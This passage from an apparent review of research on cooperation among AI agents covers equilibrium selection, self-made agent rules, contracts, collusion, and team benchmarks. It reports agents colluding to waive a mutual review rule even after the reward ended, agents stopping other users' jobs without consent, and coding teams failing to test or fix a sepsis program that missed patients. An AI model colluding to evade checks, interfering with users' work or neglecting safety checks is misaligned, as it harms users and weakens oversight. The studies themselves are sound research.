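Liang and colleagues proved that if ρ, γ and *P* are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the group meets the threshold. This result is stronger than *CoopEval*'s theorem because it rules out the bad equilibrium. But one of its conditions removes most of the dilemma by requiring ρ/*n* to exceed each agent's cost of improving its answer by one more unit. An agent that raises the group's score by a unit therefore gains more than it loses.

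In the four-player laboratory game, by contrast, a contributed unit returns only 0.4 to the contributor. To make contributing worthwhile for each player, an operator would need to add a bonus of more than 0.6 per unit, or more than 48 in total if all four players contribute their 20 units. Full contribution makes the group only 48 better off, so a bonus paid in real money would cost more than the group gains. In training, the bonus is a number and costs no money.

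Three copies of Qwen3-8B, each seeing only the previous answer, improved from 77 to 94 per cent accuracy on school-level maths problems under the new reward. One copy working alone from a few worked examples scored 92 per cent, so most of the improvement recovered what the group had lost by working together without the new reward.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, also aim for a game with only one equilibrium. They argue that teams of agents are often unreliable because several ways of working together are stable and nothing determines which one the team adopts. Their training method rewards each agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. If the weight on this reward, α, is large compared with the agents' influence on one another, only one equilibrium remains.

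In their simplest example, two agents each choose L or R. They earn 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and nothing if they differ. If each chooses L with probability *x*, an equilibrium satisfies

*x* = 1/(1 + exp(−(1.7*x* − 0.7)/α)).

At low values of α there are three solutions, including one near R. Above about 0.261, only the one near L remains, so a pair stuck on R would have to leave it, and would stay near L if α later fell again. The drawback is that the agents sometimes mismatch at random. At α = 0.27 they choose L 97 per cent of the time and earn about 0.94 on average, instead of the 1 they would earn if both always chose L.

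However, a single equilibrium need not be a good one. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the same kind of equation has no stag solution once α exceeds about 0.32, and nearly everyone hunts hare. Randomness favours the choice that is safer against an unpredictable partner, which in the L and R game is also the choice with the higher payoff.

Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE improved average scores by 4.3 percentage points when it only adjusted the models' prompts, and by 8.5 points when it also trained the models. Xie and colleagues directly checked the condition for a single equilibrium only in a small version of the card game Hanabi, because checking it in the larger tests would have taken too much computation. The gains in those larger tests are evidence that the method helps, but not that the teams had only one equilibrium.

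### Rules that agents make themselves

Agents sometimes add their own rules to the existing ones. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026), five coding agents worked on separate programming tasks but shared one machine for running code. Each had a deadline and 1,000 credits to bid for machine time. Before each allocation, the agents could exchange private messages and vote on the order. Under their instructions, bids were the main criterion.

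Some recent models nevertheless developed lasting arrangements of their own. They took turns, repaid earlier favours, and used task numbers to break ties. One agent gave up an advantage to keep a promise, explaining that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." With Claude Opus 5, reciprocity appeared in 19 per cent of negotiation rounds and concern for reputation in 30 per cent. Neither appeared with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the older Kimi K2.6.

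These arrangements depended on memory. With GLM-5.3, coalitions appeared in 27 per cent of rounds when agents kept their memory from one task to the next, and in none when they did not. Some partnerships also broke down into bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the reports agents wrote after each task may have contributed to this by encouraging agents to drop any strategy that had not led to success.

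Agents can evidently create repeated interactions and reputations on their own, but it is unclear whether this helps the group. The study did not establish whether agents finished more work under these arrangements than they would have under a central scheduler, or whether they would punish agents that broke the arrangements. Some coalitions excluded other agents, so users of cheaper models could wait longer if their agents cannot join.

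### Who enforces the rules

Each mechanism needs something that agents may not be able to provide. Reputation needs reliable records and identities that agents cannot simply discard. Mediation needs a third party that follows its published plan, and contracting needs someone who can collect the payments. The operator of the platform where agents meet is the obvious candidate to meet these needs, and it can set up the mechanisms without controlling the agents' goals.

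Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of enforcement in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. In their game, two agents cross a board of coloured squares and use up a chip of the right colour for each move. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, each leftover chip adds 5, and an agent that does not arrive gets nothing. Agents can promise to provide chips for each other's moves later, but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

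Suppose Red can reach the goal alone and finish with 70 points, while Blue lacks a red chip for one square and would get nothing. Red loses 5 points if it covers that square for Blue. If Blue makes a binding promise to give Red 10 points on arrival, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65. Without enforcement, Blue could keep the 10 points, so a self-interested Red would have no reason to help.

Wyse and colleagues tested two versions of contracts between agents. In one, a language-model judge turned the agents' agreement into short code, which made the transfers automatically once both agents had approved it. In the other, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. Ordinary language can cover more situations but leaves more room for dispute. They found that contracts could improve on plain trading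 and that their judge was highly accurate. They also explain that outside enforcement matters especially for AI agents because an operator can start and stop an agent at will, so the agent may never build a reputation that it would lose by breaking a promise.

### When cooperation is collusion

A mechanism that makes promises binding works just as well for sellers who want to fix prices. If *n* sellers share a profit of π at an agreed price, a seller that undercuts the others gains about π(1 − 1/*n*). A contract that fines the seller more than this gain makes the agreement hold even in a single round, while without a contract it holds only if there is a good chance of further rounds.

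The other mechanisms carry similar risks. Kundu and colleagues warn that agents might collude against users if they recognise each other as similar. Kumar and colleagues compare two agents taking turns at a resource to bidders who rig an auction by rotating who wins. It is harder for an operator to stop agents from remembering each other than to refuse to enforce a harmful contract.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested what happens when an operator tries to break up such collusion. Its agents checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and they learned to waive it. They kept waiving it after the reward for doing so ended. When a new agent replaced one of the pair while the reward continued, the collusion formed again, even if the new agent was a different model. In two of the three models tested, it formed faster than between two new agents. The agents' memory carried the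 collusion forward, and part of that memory was often enough to do so.

For the colluding agents this is a good equilibrium, and its persistence suggests that useful cooperation might also outlast the mechanism that started it. To test this, researchers could start agents in mutual defection, introduce a contract and later withdraw it. The *CoopEval* agents had no history of mutual defection, so their scores show how well the mechanisms help agents avoid it rather than escape it.

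## How far can results from games be trusted outside them?

Most of the results so far come from games with a few fixed options and payoffs in points, whereas companies want agents to write software, manage budgets and make bookings together. Game results are only a rough guide to that kind of work. In some models, cooperation depends heavily on trivial details such as the order of the options, and the one large study that compared how agents play games with how they work in teams found mixed associations. Groups of agents often do worse than a single agent at realistic tasks, but few of these failures look like equilibria. They usually happen because an agent lacks a fact or because no agent takes on a necessary job.

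### Reordering the options

Bin Tareaf used SILICA to test more than naming games. In 9,115 runs, his twelve small open-weight models also played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and several bargaining games. He changed one detail of the set-up at a time. Some changes only presented the same information differently, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order. Others changed the prompt's content, such as giving the agents a selfish persona.

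Swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, from 85 per cent to about 27, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40 points. A researcher could therefore have called the same model cooperative or selfish, depending on which action came first.

Changes in presentation had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content. Bin Tareaf ran each variation only ten times, however, and so could have missed smaller effects. One change had a very large effect: asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, a bigger drop than GPT-4o's in Li and Shirado's public goods game. A modest difference between two models under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence. It is better to have a pattern that holds across several wordings, as De Marzo and colleagues' conformity curves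 did.

### Like people only at the start

In SILICA's public goods game, eight of eleven models began close to the human average of about half the endowment. People's contributions then fall over the rounds to around 15 per cent. No model ended near that level, and seven of the eleven contributed more in the last round than in the first. A simple program that contributes when others do reproduced the human decline better than ten of the eleven models.

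This matters for bad equilibria because groups of people usually slide into them over several rounds. Almost none of these agents follow the same path, though an experimenter who saw only the first round would expect them to.

Letting players punish each other tends to raise contributions among people, but the models' final contributions fell when punishment was allowed in four of the nine cases Bin Tareaf could compare. They fell furthest where agents spent the most on punishment. An operator who adds punishment because it works in human studies could therefore lower contributions in a group like this.

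### Following the payoffs or a familiar script

As in the naming game, the agents might be repeating a well-known result instead of responding to the payoffs they were given. To test which it was, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour was no longer advantageous.

One test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, so accepting any offer earns the responder more, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, a responder who rejected received 40 points, so the best strategy was to reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40. Each model faced the same series of offers, from 10 to 50.

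Only R1-Distill 7B, the one model in the set with special training in reasoning, used the right threshold. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even an offer of 10 when rejecting would have earned it 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the one people use in the ordinary game.

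Qwen3-32B also seemed to follow a script in an altered prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating earned more points than defecting in every round, whatever the other player did. It cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of last rounds. Defecting in the last round is the textbook move in the ordinary game, but it lowered the model's score in this version.

Raising the reward for the better outcome might not change how agents like these behave. However, the evidence comes from small models, and Bin Tareaf turned off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning. The larger models in *CoopEval* cooperated far more once contracts made cooperation worthwhile, so they evidently responded to payoffs.

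### From game profiles to scientific reports

Even if a model's play is stable, it may not predict how the model behaves at work. Kumar and colleagues tested this directly by giving the same 41 models that did well in their weakest-link game four data-analysis tasks, such as detecting faulty sensor readings and finding medical biomarkers. In each run, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on one scientific report. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, and every call to the model drew on it.

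The study covered 17,388 runs. Another language model graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how many points out of 100 each grade changed when a model scored one standard deviation higher on a behaviour in the games, with the other behaviours held constant.

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
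| Higher payments in the collective-risk game | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Larger withdrawals in the O-Ring game | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Taking more from a shared pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| Taking more from a shared pool with sanctions | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Higher contributions in the public goods game | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

All of these associations except the +4.3 were statistically significant. The analysis controlled for model size, reasoning training, three benchmark scores, task, budget and team size. But the results do not show that cooperative models make better teams, because models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. High effort in the weakest-link game was associated with a small gain in accuracy but larger losses on other measures.

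The O-Ring game is the only one whose associations all point the same way. Ten agents in two groups of five each withdraw between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 200 to improve their own work. One agent's poor work ruins its group's output, and both groups must reach a threshold before anyone is paid. If every agent withdraws *w*, each group's output is

1,000 × (1 − *w*/20) × (*w*/10)⁵,

and each agent earns 20 − *w* if this is at least 50. At *w* = 5 the output is only 23, while at *w* = 6 it is 54 and each agent earns 14. Everyone withdrawing 6 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone withdrawing nothing, which earns them nothing. A larger withdrawal is therefore wasteful only above 6. Below that, it helps the group, so the average withdrawal is an ambiguous measure of cooperation.

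The two shared-pool rows should also be read with caution. They come from nearly the same game, yet their associations with quality are very large and in opposite directions, so a model one standard deviation higher on both would gain only 13 points. This pattern is common when two measures largely duplicate each other, and it means that neither estimate is very informative by itself. The analysis also includes eleven measures that differ only between models, with just 41 models to estimate their associations from. Its published formula has no term for other differences between models, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the study reports. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as associations and do not claim that cooperativeness caused the differences in quality.

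Prompting agents to think about what others were thinking improved their play in the games but hardly helped their reports, raising only completeness, by 2.3 points. A set of all six games takes 1.5 minutes to run, compared with 10.4 minutes for one report. But a reliable profile takes about twenty sets, which is about as long as three reports, so an operator with one particular workflow in mind might learn more by running it three times.

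### Separate agents for separate users

Tests on realistic tasks avoid the problem of transfer, though they make it harder to tell why a group failed. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues gave each simulated user an agent and compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served every user. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models. Their benchmark, MAMUBench, contains the 74 scenarios from all the settings except the merge queue. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when agents in the teams could send messages.

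| What the users share | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for research computing | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead who ranked jobs by value |
| A queue for merging code before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Knowing the priority order (97% with a lead who also cut the last item) |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled | 70.5% | Explicit booking instructions (95.3%) |
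| A group food order or booking | About twice the team's success rate | – | No checkout until the agent had read its messages |

Larger teams often had fewer active members. In the computing setting, 66 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5 agents in teams of four ever acted, an average of 2.6 per team, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, an average of 1.6. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a run can have a high total score even when individual users are harmed.

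In the clinic scenarios where some patients' details arrived over several calls, some agent held all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of the cases that Claude Opus 5's team missed, so missing information does not seem to explain most of the failures. The agents typically booked urgent patients for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. The team outperformed the coordinator after it was given an instruction to insist on a same-day visit and two others about following up on information. The coordinator did not get these instructions, so the comparison shows that the team's problem was easy to fix, but not that teams are better.

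In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's special request, but had it in view at checkout only 47 to 67 per cent of the time, usually because the message was unread. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with Claude Opus 5 and changed nothing, 45.5 per cent succeeded, so chance had played a part. The success rate was 47.4 per cent when only a lead could check out, and 73.1 per cent when checkout was instead blocked while messages were unread. A lead was the best remedy for the computing budget but barely helped here, because a lead can also order before reading its messages.

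### Checks that nobody makes

Agents can also neglect a job that any of them could do. Anthropic had earlier found that teams of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why by comparing one Claude agent with a team of a manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

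The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 have sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient. The test therefore measured which goal the agents gave up, and a safer program was necessarily more expensive.

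A small gap between teams and a single agent on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Claude Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 percentage points. But in the sepsis task, the detection rate for teams of Mythos Preview was 59 points lower than for a single agent, and for teams of Claude Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower.

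Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

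This is good evidence but not proof. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, though the effect varied between models. Having the manager set out the safety requirements in a document raised it by 15 points on its own. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and gave the most reliable results across both programming tasks. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not close the gap either, which suggests that it matters to make one particular agent responsible for safety.

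### Working on the same code

Naming a leader made little difference in another of Anthropic's experiments. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The prompts left them to organise themselves, assigned types of team, or put one agent in charge as chief executive. All of the games were poor, but the models handled shared code in very different ways.

Agents proposed changes that the group then had to merge into the common version. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 proposals, but few were merged, often because they conflicted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their proposals merged, largely because the typical agent worked on files that few others edited. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared a lot of code and still merged most of their work. An operator who counted only merged proposals would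 have mistaken the largely separate work of the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents for collaboration.

Working separately makes sense when a task splits into independent parts. Anthropic also had a group of 45 agents search for security flaws in open-source software. In the code that both the group and agents working alone covered, the group found flaws about as efficiently. Working separately causes problems when one agent's work affects another's.

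*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation between agents on 652 programming tasks. Two agents each add a feature to the same software, working on separate copies and exchanging messages. The features are compatible, but in 77 per cent of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Messages reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke commitments and made wrong assumptions about their partner's work. The models date from 2025, so newer pairs may do better.

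Some tasks need a group because no member has all the skills. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, set 100 such tasks in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents might have to mine ore, smelt it and forge swords. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 52 per cent. To separate poor communication from other problems, Shu and colleagues changed what its agents could share:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
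|---|---|
| Human-written plan, no messages | 17.6% |
| No messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team with messages | 52.0% |
| One agent reads every message and coordinates | 60.0% |

Messages helped a great deal, and a plan could not replace them, perhaps because agents that cannot talk cannot repair a plan when it goes wrong. But even with a coordinator that read everything, 40 per cent of tasks failed, so planning and managing resources accounted for much of the difficulty. The last increase in the table may also be smaller than it looks. Most of the comparison scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, and the ordinary team scored 54.3 per cent on a 35-task subset that Shu and colleagues used elsewhere. If they used the same subset here, the coordinator completed only two more tasks than the ordinary team.

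### Which failures need an escape

In most of these failures, one agent could improve the outcome by itself if it had the right information, a clear duty or more skill, so the group has no bad equilibrium to escape. An agent that orders food too early could read its messages first, and an idle agent could submit its user's jobs. A coder could test the sepsis program, as the same model often does when it works alone. Both agents in each *CooperBench* pair want compatible code, so either would have good reason to adapt if it knew exactly what its partner was writing.

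The computing budget looks more like a social dilemma, because the group does best if agents with less important jobs let others go first, but an agent that waits gets nothing for its own user. Yet teams improved even when the lead could only give advice, which didn't change any agent's incentives. Advice should have achieved little if selfishness had been the main obstacle, so the agents seem mostly to have lacked a common plan.

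A job queue in another of Anthropic's tests is the clearest candidate for a bad equilibrium. Agents with no other way to coordinate set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about one for every 20,500 requests. If places go to whoever asks most often, an agent that slows down alone loses its chance, although all of them would do better with fewer requests. The agents would have to slow down together, or the operator would have to limit how often each can ask, because better information would not solve the problem.

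The way agents in the game-building groups kept to their own files could be another case. If all the others do this, an agent that starts editing their files risks conflicts for little gain. But Anthropic did not test whether more sharing would have produced a better game, so nobody knows whether keeping to their own files was bad for the group.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A contract won't help an agent that hasn't read its messages, and reminding an agent to read them is no use if it floods a queue because the others do. An operator can't work out which remedy to try from a benchmark that reports only a success rate.

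None of the eight benchmarks below puts a group in an established bad equilibrium and then tests whether it gets out. HiddenBench comes closest.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Does the group start in a bad state? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Sharing a resource without exhausting it | No, the resource starts full | Poor planning can look like greed |
| HiddenBench | Pooling facts that only single members know | Partly, since the shared facts mislead | Every task has misleading shared facts, which real decisions may not |
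| GT-HarmBench | Choices in risky situations built as two-player games | No | One choice, against a copy of the same model |
| CoopEval | Whether rule changes make cooperation hold | No | Only one or two versions of each rule |
| SILICA | Whether play matches people, survives rewording and follows payoffs | Only its minority tests start from a convention, and that convention is no worse than the alternative | Small models, mostly without reasoning |
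| MAMUBench | Separate agents for users who share a resource | No | Very costly: one pass with Claude Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens |
| CooperBench | Two agents adding features to the same software | No | Only pairs, and each agent sees only its own feature |
| AgentWorld | Long tasks for agents with different skills | No | Failures mix poor coordination with poor planning |
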